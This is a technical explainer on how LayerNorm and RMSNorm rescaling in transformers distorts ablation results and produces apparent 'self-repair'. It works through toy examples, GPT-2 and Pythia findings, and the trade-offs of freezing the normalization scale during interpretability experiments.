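# Normalization layers as a coupling among the components of a transformer

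## Normalization, ablation and self-repair explained

A normalization layer rescales a vector of numbers to a standard size before the next computation in a neural network uses it. Transformers, the networks behind almost all large language models, contain dozens of these layers, which engineers add to keep training stable. The layers complicate mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal parts of a model produce a given output. Researchers in this field commonly switch off one part and see how the output changes. But a normalization layer divides by a number that depends on everything earlier parts have computed, so switching off one part changes how much all the others count, even if none of them behaves differently. A researcher who overlooks this can mistake rescaling for an adaptive response inside the model.

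### The residual stream and the logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. For each position it keeps a vector, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Attention layers contain several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers apply a set of neurons to each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 blocks, each with one attention layer of 12 heads and one MLP layer.

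Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and stress that it is nothing more than the sum of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs. The heads within a layer add up too. Textbooks stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one output matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer as a sum of separate head outputs. So the final residual stream at a position is

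r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where each c is the output of one component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count as a component anything that adds to the stream: the embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron if one wants to cut that finely.

The model makes its prediction by normalizing r and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, but it would look like an effect on the token of interest, so Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before measuring anything.

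### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and what folds away

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the original version, LayerNorm, to shorten training and to stabilize the internal states of recurrent networks. For a vector x with d entries it computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / S + β

μ = (1/d) Σ xⱼ  and  S = √( (1/d) Σ (xⱼ − μ)² + ε )

The layer subtracts the mean μ (centring), divides by the scale S, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β. S is the length of the centred vector divided by √d, apart from a tiny constant ε that only prevents division by zero.

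RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed on the hypothesis that rescaling and not centring explains LayerNorm's success, leaves out the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / S  with  S = √( (1/d) Σ xⱼ² )

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid around the origin whose shape depends only on the gain. RMSNorm preserves the direction of its input x but not its length. Meta's LLaMA models use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 uses LayerNorm.

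The first transformers normalized the stream itself after each addition. Later models moved normalization inside the block, where it acts only on the copy of the stream that attention or the MLP takes as input, and added one more normalization layer at the end. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes both arrangements. The purpose of the change was again to improve training. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that the older arrangement produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so the learning rate must start very low, while the newer arrangement avoids this problem. GPT-2 uses the newer arrangement, with a normalization layer before attention and another before the MLP in each block, and a last one before the unembedding, for a total of 25 in GPT-2 small.

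Most of the LayerNorm formula turns out to be harmless for interpretability. Take the gain and bias first. The next operation is always multiplication by some weight matrix W plus a bias b, and, writing x̂ for the centred and divided vector,

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

so one can fold γ and β into W and b once and then forget them. Centring is linear as well. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, and this deletes a single direction of the residual stream. Everything that adds to the stream ends in a matrix of its own, so one can apply the deletion there instead. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) established that a transformer of the newer arrangement with LayerNorm is arithmetically equivalent to one with RMSNorm. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization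 with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, extended the argument to arbitrary networks. If every branch that feeds a sum has zero mean, so does the sum, and centring each branch's weights makes the later centring step redundant. Their converted models ran 2 to 12 percent faster with unchanged predictions.

The division by S is different, because S depends on the input and no fixed matrix can stand in for it. (Batch normalization, the older technique, divides by a stored constant once training is over, and so folds away completely.) After folding, the logit of a token t is

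logit(t) = (1/S) · (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) + constant

where w is the folded unembedding row for t. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, use a sum of this form to analyse how much each layer contributes to a prediction. As bookkeeping for one finished run it is exact. It is not a forecast of what happens when somebody removes c₁, because S comes from the same sum, and the factor 1/S in front of all the other terms moves too.

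The order of attention and the MLP within a block also matters for the experiments. In GPT-2 they run in sequence, so attention adds its output to the stream and the MLP takes the updated stream as input. Pythia, a family of open research models, uses parallel blocks, in which both take the same input and the model adds both outputs at the end. A head in the last block of GPT-2 can therefore influence the final MLP, while a head in the last block of a Pythia model is followed only by the final normalization and the unembedding.

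### Ablation and three ways to measure a component

Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run and letting the computation continue. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on another input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred means to zeros because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a built-in constant.

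Researchers use at least three different numbers to describe a component. A toy model with a four-entry residual stream and RMSNorm (gain already folded in) can distinguish them. Suppose the final stream is (8, 6, 0, 0), where one attention head contributed (0, 6, 0, 0) and everything else contributed (8, 0, 0, 0). The scale is √(100/4) = 5. If the unembedding row for the correct token is (1, 1, 0, 0), its logit is 14/5 = 2.8.

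| Quantity | Procedure | Logit without the head | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale contribution | Remove the head's term and keep the scale at 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Direct effect | Remove the head from the final stream and recompute the scale, now 4 | 8/4 = 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Total effect | Zero-ablate the head during the run; a later MLP now adds an extra (0, 1, 0, 0), and the scale is about 4.03 | 9/4.03 ≈ 2.23 | 0.57 |

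The fixed-scale contribution is also called direct logit attribution. It takes little compute because one ordinary run gives it for every component, whereas the total effect needs a separate run for each ablation.

Self-repair is the drop in the logit expected from a component's fixed-scale contribution, minus the drop that follows its ablation. In the toy model it is 1.2 − 0.57 = 0.63, and 0.4 of that is present before the MLP changes. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. With resample ablation, one should strictly also subtract the substitute output's contribution, but this is usually close to zero when the substitute comes from unrelated text. Self-repair is negative when removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream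 breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

The literature uses "direct effect" for two different rows of the table. Rushing and Nanda use it for the fixed-scale contribution, as do McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) in *The Hydra Effect*. The latter follow causal inference and define it as the change in output when one variable changes and all the others, including the scale, keep their original values. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, instead subtract the component from the final stream and recompute the scale. Both definitions are defensible, and which is right depends on whether one regards the scale as an intermediate variable or as part of the final readout. Wang and colleagues use the same name for a broader quantity, since their method freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs and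 normalization layers. From here on, "direct effect" means only the version with a recomputed scale, and "fixed-scale contribution" means the version with the scale held fixed.

### How researchers came upon self-repair

Wang and colleagues first found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small performs one narrow language task, finishing a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and it was higher 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model, but this is not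 comparable with the 99.3 percent, which only records which of the two names scored higher.

Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Mean-ablating all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, although it should have ruined the performance. Several heads that had contributed little began to copy the name, and the team labelled eight of them backup name mover heads. Two other heads that normally suppress the right name suppressed it less, and one of them even switched to supporting it. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so might favour spare capacity. They also listed the effect of the normalization layers among the things they did not understand.

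McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared the fixed-scale contribution to the top-scoring token with the total effect of resample-ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Some late MLP layers, which ordinarily lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that token was ablated. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses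 together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training may occasionally break components and so favour robust networks, but they called this a conjecture. (Their equations give attention and the MLP the same input, as in a parallel block, although they write that the MLP layers follow attention.) The ablated run recomputes the final normalization scale, while the contribution it is compared with is calculated at a fixed scale, so part of the disagreement between the two measures could arise without any layer changing its output. The study did not measure that part separately.

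Later in 2023, McDougall and colleagues explained part of the original case. They had identified heads that suppress a token that earlier heads favour, and when the earlier heads are ablated, these heads have less to suppress. Every explanation up to this point relied on later components changing their behaviour after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda then found self-repair even where no later attention head or MLP could compensate. They resample-ablated the attention heads of Pythia-1B one at a time, over a million tokens of ordinary text from the model's training data. Ablating many of the heads, including some in the last layer, reduced the logit by less than the head's fixed-scale contribution. Because Pythia-1B has parallel blocks, only the final normalization and a fixed matrix lie between a last-layer head and the logits. When they held every later component at its original output and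 let only the normalization scale change, they roughly estimated that the logit still recovered about 30 percent of a head's contribution.

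## How removing one component rescales the others

The algebra is simplest for a head in the last block of a parallel model, since removing it changes only the final sum and the scale. The general case needs a few more terms.

### The change in the logit

Let r be the final residual stream with its mean already removed, c the head's output, and w the folded unembedding row for the correct token. Leaving out the constant that comes from the biases, the original logit is

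logit = w·r / S

An ablation changes c by some amount Δc. The stream becomes r + Δc, its scale becomes S', and the new logit is

logit' = w·r / S' + w·Δc / S'

Researchers measure contributions at the original scale, so Rushing and Nanda rewrite both terms with S in the denominator:

logit' = (S/S') · (w·r / S) + (S/S') · (w·Δc / S)

Here w·r/S is the old logit and w·Δc/S is the change in the head's fixed-scale contribution. Subtracting the old logit from both sides leaves

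Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × old logit + (S/S') × change in fixed-scale contribution

The factor S/S' is the scale ratio. When it equals 1, the logit changes by exactly what the head contributed. A ratio above 1 enlarges both the token's original logit and the loss from removing the head, but the logit usually grows by more because it is usually much larger than the head's contribution. In the toy model with a four-entry stream, the scale fell from 5 to 4, so the ratio is 1.25 and the logit changes by 0.25 × 2.8 − 1.25 × 1.2 = −0.8, which is the direct effect found there.

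For zero ablation the formula has a simpler form. If the head contributed f, the change in its contribution is −f, and the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling is

Δlogit + f = (S/S' − 1) × (old logit − f)

The last bracket is what everything except the head contributed. A head can therefore show an ablation effect even if it contributes nothing to the token's logit. For example, if f = 0, the old logit is 12 and the ratio is 1.02, removing the head raises the logit by 0.24. Rescaling by a ratio above 1 raises the correct token's logit only if the other components' total contribution to it is positive, and lowers it further if that total is negative.

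Researchers centre the logits first, so "negative" here means below the average over the vocabulary. Without centring, a ratio of 1.02 would increase an offset of 20 shared by all the logits by 0.4, which would look like self-repair.

### When the scale falls

Since S is proportional to the length of r, the scale ratio is the old length divided by the new one. Under zero ablation the new stream is r − c, and

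|r − c|² = |r|² − 2 r·c + |c|²

The length falls when 2 r·c is larger than |c|². Writing r·c as |r| |c| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the component and the stream, the condition is

cos θ > |c| / (2|r|)

If a stream has length 100 and a component has length 10, with a cosine of 0.25 between them, removing the component changes the squared length from 10,000 to 10,000 − 500 + 100 = 9,600. The new length is about 98, and the ratio of the old length to the new is about 1.02. With a cosine of 0.05, the two corrections are −100 and +100, so they cancel and the scale does not change.

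The threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because r includes c. In this example, a component at right angles to the sum of all the others still has a cosine of 0.10 with the full stream, and removing it gives a ratio of 1.005. For the scale to stay the same or rise, the other components must point somewhat against the one removed. Rushing and Nanda expect the outputs to line up instead for heads that matter on a given token, because if a head strongly predicts the right word, other components are probably predicting it too. They add that a substitute output from unrelated text is unlikely to line up with the stream and so does not restore the lost length. However, a substitute of length 10 at right angles to what remains would restore a little of it, bringing the ratio in the example from 1.02 down to about 1.015.

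A component's length relative to the stream depends on depth. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) studied randomly initialized networks that, like GPT-2, normalize the input to each block. The stream's length grew with the square root of the number of blocks, since each block added a vector of roughly constant length, nearly at right angles to the stream. Late blocks in such a network would have less and less influence on the scale. In trained language models, however, earlier work cited by Rushing and Nanda found that the stream's length grew exponentially with depth, which requires late layers to add long vectors. Rushing and Nanda found it unsurprising that zero-ablating a single last-layer head could shorten the stream by around 5 percent.

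A reduction of that size can reverse the sign of an ablation result. The table continues the example with a head that contributes 0.5 to an old logit of 12, using scale ratios rounded to two decimals.

| Cosine of head with stream | Scale ratio | Change from rescaling the old logit | Change from removing the head, rescaled | Total change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.97 | −0.36 | −0.485 | −0.845 |
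| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.02 | +0.24 | −0.51 | −0.27 |
| 0.51 | 1.05 | +0.60 | −0.525 | +0.075 |

The head contributes the same amount to the correct token's logit in every row. At a ratio of 1.02, removing the head lowers that logit by only about half as much as expected, and at 1.05 removing it raises the logit, even though the head's own contribution is positive. Removing a component raises a positive logit whenever the component's share of the logit is smaller than the fraction by which the scale falls. Here the head supplies 4.2 percent of the logit, while a ratio of 1.05 means that the scale has fallen by 4.8 percent.

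Direct effects do not add up to the logit because the components share a scale. In the toy model, the head and "everything else" contributed 1.2 and 1.6 at the fixed scale, which sum to the logit of 2.8. Removing either one and recomputing the scale leaves a logit of 2.0, so each has a direct effect of 0.8, and together they account for only 1.6. Baroni and colleagues found that the fixed-scale and recomputed-scale measures also differ across the attention heads of GPT-2 small, by about 49 percent of the average direct effect.

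### When later components respond as well

Most ablations also change the output of something further on. The derivation still goes through, with every change added up before the scale acts on it:

logit' = (S/S') × (old logit + sum of all changes in fixed-scale contributions)

In the toy model's total effect, the head's contribution falls by 1.2 and the MLP's rises by 0.2. The contributions then sum to 2.8 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.8, and multiplying by a ratio of about 1.24 gives the logit of 2.23. Of the 0.63 of self-repair, the MLP accounts for 0.2 and the change in scale for 0.43.

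In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) apply the same accounting to indirect object identification. They zero-ablate the heads that retrieve the right name, measure how every other component's contribution changes with the scale held at its original value, and attribute the rest of the observed change to normalization. They caution that this remainder does not represent another group of compensating components. The terms add up to the observed change almost exactly, with a discrepancy below 0.004 logits in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. That discrepancy came from the normalization layer's bias, which the model adds after dividing by the scale.

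However, the split between the MLP and the scale depends on a convention, because the scale also amplifies the MLP's extra output. Measured at the new scale, that output contributes 0.25 instead of 0.2, which leaves 0.38 for normalization. The total is the same either way. Two analyses of the same ablation can therefore report different normalization shares while agreeing on what happened in the model, so a reader comparing them should check the scale at which each one measured the responses.

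### What the final scale cannot do

The final normalization layer divides every component's output by the same positive number. Changing that number can make the model more or less confident but, biases aside, cannot change the ranking of the tokens. Suppose two tokens have logits of 12 and 10 and no other token matters. The leading token has a probability of 88.1 percent. Multiplying both logits by 1.05 widens the gap from 2 to 2.1 and raises the probability to 89.1 percent, the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature by about 5 percent. If the top token changes after an ablation, the cause is therefore the missing contribution or a later component's response, unless the tokens were nearly tied. In a near tie, rescaling can change the order because it doesn't affect the part of each logit that comes from the bias.

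Small ratios still matter when the logit gap between tokens is large. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits by 0.2. For comparison, they consider a head's contribution significant in many models once it exceeds 1, and it rarely reaches 4.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, work out what would happen if removing a component changed only the scale. Every remaining component's contribution would be multiplied by the same positive factor, S/S', so none could change sign or move by more than |S/S' − 1| times its original size. If the factor were above 1, components that lower the correct token's logit would lower it more, whereas researchers who say that such a component compensates usually mean that it lowers the logit less. The factor was below 1 in some of their interventions.

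A normalization layer computes a separate scale for each token position, using only the entries of that position's vector. Removing a head's output at the fifth token therefore directly changes the scale only at that token. The removal can affect other positions only if a later attention layer copies information from the fifth token to them, and in a language model those positions must come later in the text. An ablation in the last block doesn't affect other positions, because no attention layer follows it. If the researcher ablates the head at all positions, as Gupta and colleagues do, each position gets its own ratio, and one average over a text can hide large differences between tokens.

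### Normalization inside the network

Removing a component rescales the others by one common factor only at the end of the model. In GPT-2's arrangement, which Everett describes as the standard one today, removing an early component also changes the scale of the input to nearly everything after it. Baroni and colleagues name this as one reason why interactions between components are hard to analyse. The effect of the rescaled input on each later component depends on what that component computes.

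An attention head uses its input to decide how much weight to give each earlier position and to copy a vector from each position in proportion to that weight. The copying is linear, so with fixed weights, a 5 percent larger input at the source gives a 5 percent larger output, biases aside. But rescaling the input also changes the weights, which come from a softmax over scores. Each score is the product of a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one. Scaling the input at the current position by 1.05 multiplies all the scores by 1.05 and concentrates the attention. Scaling the input at a single earlier position by 1.05 multiplies only that position's score. If its score was 2.95 and a competitor's was 3, it is now about 3.10 and the head attends most to a different token. An intermediate scale can therefore reorder the positions that a head attends to, although the final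 scale cannot reorder the output tokens.

MLPs also respond unevenly to rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues set out the arithmetic for four recent open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Each neuron computes two numbers from the normalized input, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. With the SiLU function that Llama uses, a gate value of 2 and a second value of 1, increasing the input by 5 percent raises both numbers by 5 percent and the neuron's output by 11.5 percent. If the gate value is −2 instead, the output grows by only 0.9 percent. The same rescaling therefore amplifies some neurons far more than others, so the MLP's output to the residual stream changes direction as well as size.

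The model then adds these altered outputs to the residual stream, which has not been rescaled, and the next layer computes a new scale from the sum. No single ratio describes the overall effect, so finding it requires running the model.

### The Jacobian

Many attribution methods use derivatives in place of ablations, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every component at once. The Jacobian is the matrix that says how each output of a layer responds to a tiny change in each input. For RMSNorm with the gain folded away and ε ignored, it is

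∂(r/S)/∂r = (1/S) (I − uuᵀ)  with  u = r/|r|

LayerNorm has one more factor, the centring matrix. If the scale S were constant, the Jacobian would be I/S. The extra term −uuᵀ arises because S depends on the stream r. As a result, the layer cancels the part of a small change that lies along r and passes through only the part at right angles to it. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) derives this and shows that the error of the approximation grows with the square of the change's length relative to the stream.

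Applied to the removal of a component c with contribution f, the Jacobian predicts

Δlogit ≈ −f + (|c|/|r|) cos θ × old logit

This is a first-order approximation of the ablation formula, with (|c|/|r|) cos θ replacing S/S' − 1. In the running example, it gives 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 instead of about 0.02, and so a loss of 0.2 logits instead of 0.27. It also wrongly predicts amplification for every positive cosine, because it omits the second-order |c|² term that creates the threshold. The approximation is reasonable for one head but poor for a whole layer whose output norm is nearly as large as the residual stream's.

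The projection has its largest effect on a component that points exactly along the stream. If the component c is one tenth of the stream r, it supplies one tenth of the logit when the scale is held fixed. Removing c leaves 0.9 r, which normalizes to the same vector as r, so the output doesn't change. This counts as complete self-repair by the usual definition, even though no other component has changed its output.

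The projection causes a problem for gradient × input, a common attribution method that multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to it and treats the products as shares of the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that passing these shares back through a LayerNorm multiplies their total by ε / (ε + variance of the input). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total remains, because making the whole input 1 percent larger barely changes the normalized output. They fix this by treating the scale as a constant when computing derivatives, which makes the layer linear and restores the total. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule works for RMSNorm. At the final layer, this fix gives the fixed-scale contributions.

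The projection term removes only one direction out of hundreds or thousands, so for some questions it is negligible. Everett tested whether it explains why gradients in some deep networks collapse onto a few directions. In random networks of width 256, it accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the full rank, or about one direction. The term is not negligible for ablation, because component outputs are not random directions. The stream is their sum, so many of them lie partly along the direction that the projection removes.

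### Intact mechanisms and changed contributions

Ablation studies rest on an assumption of modularity. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, defines a mechanism as modular if one can in principle change the behaviour of one part independently of the others. Whether a normalized transformer qualifies depends on what one takes the behaviour of a part to be. Suppose a researcher draws an arrow from each component straight to the logit and labels it with the component's contribution, w·c/S. Removing one component changes the labels on all the other arrows, so modularity fails. But the researcher can give the scale a place of its own in the graph:

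r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

S = |r| / √d

logit = w·r / S + constant

Zero-ablating c₁ replaces only the equation that determined c₁. All the others still hold, including the equation for S, though S takes a different value. This fits the usual notion of an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as breaking the link between one variable and its causes while leaving every other causal relationship alone. Each remaining component computes the same function as before, but its effective contribution changes, just as a shop's market share rises when a competitor closes, even if the shop sells no more than it used to.

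The graph also shows why two measures of the same head can disagree. The head affects the logit through both the sum r and S. The fixed-scale contribution holds S fixed, so it includes only the effect through r, while the direct effect lets S vary and includes both. The two effects can cancel, as they do for a component parallel to the stream. The encyclopedia entry discusses a case of this kind, in which a variable is a direct cause of an outcome but changing it makes no difference overall.

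We can't tell rescaling from backup just by finding that the remaining components' mechanisms are intact. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small also compute the same function after an ablation as before, and their output changes because their input does. The encyclopedia entry describes how a geneticist would handle a similar problem, in which one gene becomes active only when a second is disabled. The geneticist would keep the second gene inactive, vary the first, and see whether the trait changes. Rushing and Nanda did the equivalent for a transformer by letting only the normalization scale respond, so the recovery that remained must have come from the scale.

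## Choosing an ablation and deciding whether to hold the scale fixed

Anyone who ablates a component has to decide what to replace it with and whether to let the normalization scale change in response. Both decisions affect S', the scale after the intervention, and therefore the size of the measured effect. A researcher who instead computes fixed-scale contributions from one ordinary run doesn't need a replacement and has already chosen to hold the scale constant.

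### The replacement value

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove a head's original output c, but they leave residual streams of different lengths. The difference is easiest to calculate for a last-layer head in a parallel model, where only the final scale can respond. Let m be the head's average output and V the variance of its output, summed over all entries of the vector. Zero ablation leaves the stream r − c, and mean ablation leaves r − c + m. Resample ablation leaves r − c + c', where c' is the head's output on unrelated text. Since c' equals m on average and does not depend on the current prompt,

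average of |r − c + c'|² = |r − c + m|² + V

Mean ablation usually leaves a shorter residual stream than resample ablation, because it removes the head's variation from prompt to prompt without replacing it. Zero ablation also removes the head's mean output m, which shortens the stream further unless m points clearly against the other components.

The measurements by Rushing and Nanda follow this order. They ablated head L11H2 of Pythia-160M (layer 11, head 2, counting from zero) in all three ways over a million tokens. They then compared the scale before and after ablation on the 2 percent of tokens where the head's fixed-scale contribution was largest.

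| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Tokens with a scale ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Its output on other text | 90.66% |
| Mean | Its average output over a batch | 98.75% |
| Zero | Zeros | 100% |

These percentages count how often the remaining components were amplified, not by how much, so a ratio of 1.001 counts the same as one of 1.05. Rushing and Nanda also picked this head because it shows the effect well, and on tokens where a head contributes strongly, its output is more likely to align with the residual stream. The ranking of the three methods is therefore more likely to hold for other heads than the percentages are.

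Mean ablation preserves a component's average output, but the scale depends on squared entries, and a component that no longer varies adds less to them on average. The figure for mean ablation may therefore surprise people who use means to keep the model close to normal operation. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), which mean-ablates whole attention and MLP layers, describes the method as preserving global activation statistics.

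Zero ablation can even reverse the sign of a head's measured effect. Rushing and Nanda plotted the effect of ablating another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, which their text calls L11H10 and their caption L11H0. On some tokens, zeroing the head raised the logit of the correct token although the head had contributed positively to it. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each block, so no attention head or MLP comes after a last-layer head to compensate, and the smaller scale must have caused the increase. Someone who saw only the ablation result would wrongly conclude that the head had lowered the correct token's logit.

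Heads differ in how much the choice of ablation affects the scale. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of head L11H3 changed the scale much more than the alternatives did, while for L11H11 (labeled L11H10 in the caption) all three methods gave similar scale ratios. GPT-2's final MLP comes after these heads and may respond to the ablation, so the ratios could include its changes as well. A researcher can't predict how much the scale will change from the type of ablation alone, and has to measure the ratio for the head being ablated.

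Resample ablation disturbs the scale least and is the better default for studying what a head does on a particular prompt. It adds noise because each substitute brings in content from some other text, so one should average over several. Mean ablation avoids that noise but slightly shortens the residual stream vector. Neither method guarantees a normal internal state. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablated model may have a set of activations that no input could produce.

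### Freezing the scale during an ablation

One can also stop the scale from moving. The procedure takes two runs:

1. Run the model on the unmodified text and record S at every normalization layer and token position.
2. Run it again with the ablation in place, and make the chosen normalization layers divide by the recorded S instead of computing a new one.

For GPT-2 small and a text of 512 tokens, the record of scales holds only 25 × 512 = 12,800 numbers. Without an ablation, the second run should reproduce the first exactly, so this is a quick test of the code. The mean μ should be recomputed in the second run, because centring is already linear and a frozen μ would fail to remove any change shared equally by all entries, as the real layer does.

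The effect of freezing only the last normalization layer can be calculated from an ordinary ablation, without another run, by subtracting the constant that comes from the biases and multiplying each logit by S'/S. In the toy model with a four-entry stream, ordinary ablation of the head left a logit of 2.23 at a scale of 4.03. At the original scale of 5, the logit would be 2.23 × 4.03/5 = 1.8, so the drop from 2.8 is 1.0 instead of 0.57.

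Freezing every layer does need the second run. Each attention layer and MLP then receives an input divided by its old scale, so its output differs from what it would be in an ordinary ablation, and this difference carries into later layers. The two versions of freezing give the same result for a last-layer head in a parallel model, because nothing lies between the head and the final scale.

Whether to hold the scale fixed depends on the question. With a live scale, the experiment measures how the model's output would change if the component were gone. An engineer who wants to delete heads to make a model cheaper to run needs this measurement, because the smaller model will recompute its scales. With the scale frozen everywhere, the experiment measures how the output changes when later components can respond to the missing content but not to the change in the stream's overall size. This suits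 a researcher who wants to know which components use a head's information or compensate for its removal.

Freezing the scale is the reverse of Rushing and Nanda's experiment, which froze everything except the scale. The two results need not add up to the full self-repair, because a scale that is free to change also amplifies whatever later components add. In the toy model, the two results are 0.4 and 0.2, and the full self-repair is 0.63.

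#### For and against

Rushing and Nanda recommend controlling how far an ablation takes the model from its usual states, by avoiding zero ablation or by freezing the normalization layers. They also suggest path patching, which passes the replaced output only to selected later components. They found that the repair through the scale was a by-product of how ablations change the stream's length, though they had first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They suspect that other cases of self-repair may have similarly uninteresting causes. If amplification is a by-product of the experiment, removing it should give a clearer view of the model's circuits.

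Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested this on the backup name mover heads of GPT-2 small. Their method measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name mover heads already removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. There were 141 candidate heads, including eight known backups. They scored the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The AUC was 0.941 with live normalization and 0.983 when they replayed the ablated runs with the denominators recorded on the clean run. With the denominators fixed, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

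So rescaling had made many unrelated heads look slightly more important, and freezing removed more of that background than of the signal. The result supports freezing as a way to search for backups, but it doesn't establish that the frozen run is closer to how the model works, because the score only measures agreement with a list of heads that other researchers compiled.

One argument against freezing the scale is that the real model does rescale. Another is that freezing can put the model in a state it never enters on its own. With the gain folded away, the output of RMSNorm always has length √d, which is 2 in the toy model. After the head is removed and the scale held at 5, the frozen layer outputs (8, 0, 0, 0)/5 = (1.6, 0, 0, 0), which has length 1.6. No input to the real layer could produce that vector, and any later MLP that received it would get a shorter input than any in training.

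Freezing the scale keeps each remaining component's contribution to the normalized vector at its original size, but leaves the whole vector with the wrong length. Recomputing the scale corrects the length by enlarging every remaining contribution. For a single head with a ratio of 1.02, the frozen vector's length is off by only 2 percent, which matters little. The error matters more when somebody removes a whole layer or a dozen heads at once, and the frozen result is then better used to separate causes than to predict the model's behaviour.

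Some components act mainly through the scale. Baroni and colleagues studied confidence neurons, which add long vectors to the stream that favour no particular token. These vectors increase the final scale, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less sure. If the final scale were frozen, ablating such a neuron would change the prediction very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

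Freezing the scale makes little sense when an intervention removes most of the stream. The logit lens, for example, shows what a model would predict at an intermediate layer by applying the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream there, which is equivalent to zero-ablating every later layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the method to a chess-playing network that uses the older arrangement, in which the stream itself is normalized. It recomputes the mean and the scale for the shortened computation so that they match the vectors being analysed. In a language model whose stream grows with depth, dividing an early stream by the final scale would shrink the logits towards zero and make every prediction look uncertain.

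### What a fixed scale costs in attribution

Many studies use the fixed-scale contribution as their measure of importance without ablating anything. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* does this, holding the stream's standard deviation at its value from the ordinary run. The paper calls the fixed scale an approximation and uses it because the contributions then add up to approximately the correct token's logit. Direct effects don't have this property if the scale is recomputed.

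Baroni and colleagues measured the gap between the two quantities on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection. They computed both quantities for each attention head of GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token, and then divided the average absolute gap by the average absolute direct effect.

| Model | Gap as a share of the average direct effect | 95% confidence interval |
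|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| LN-free model, fine-tuned to work with a constant scale | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

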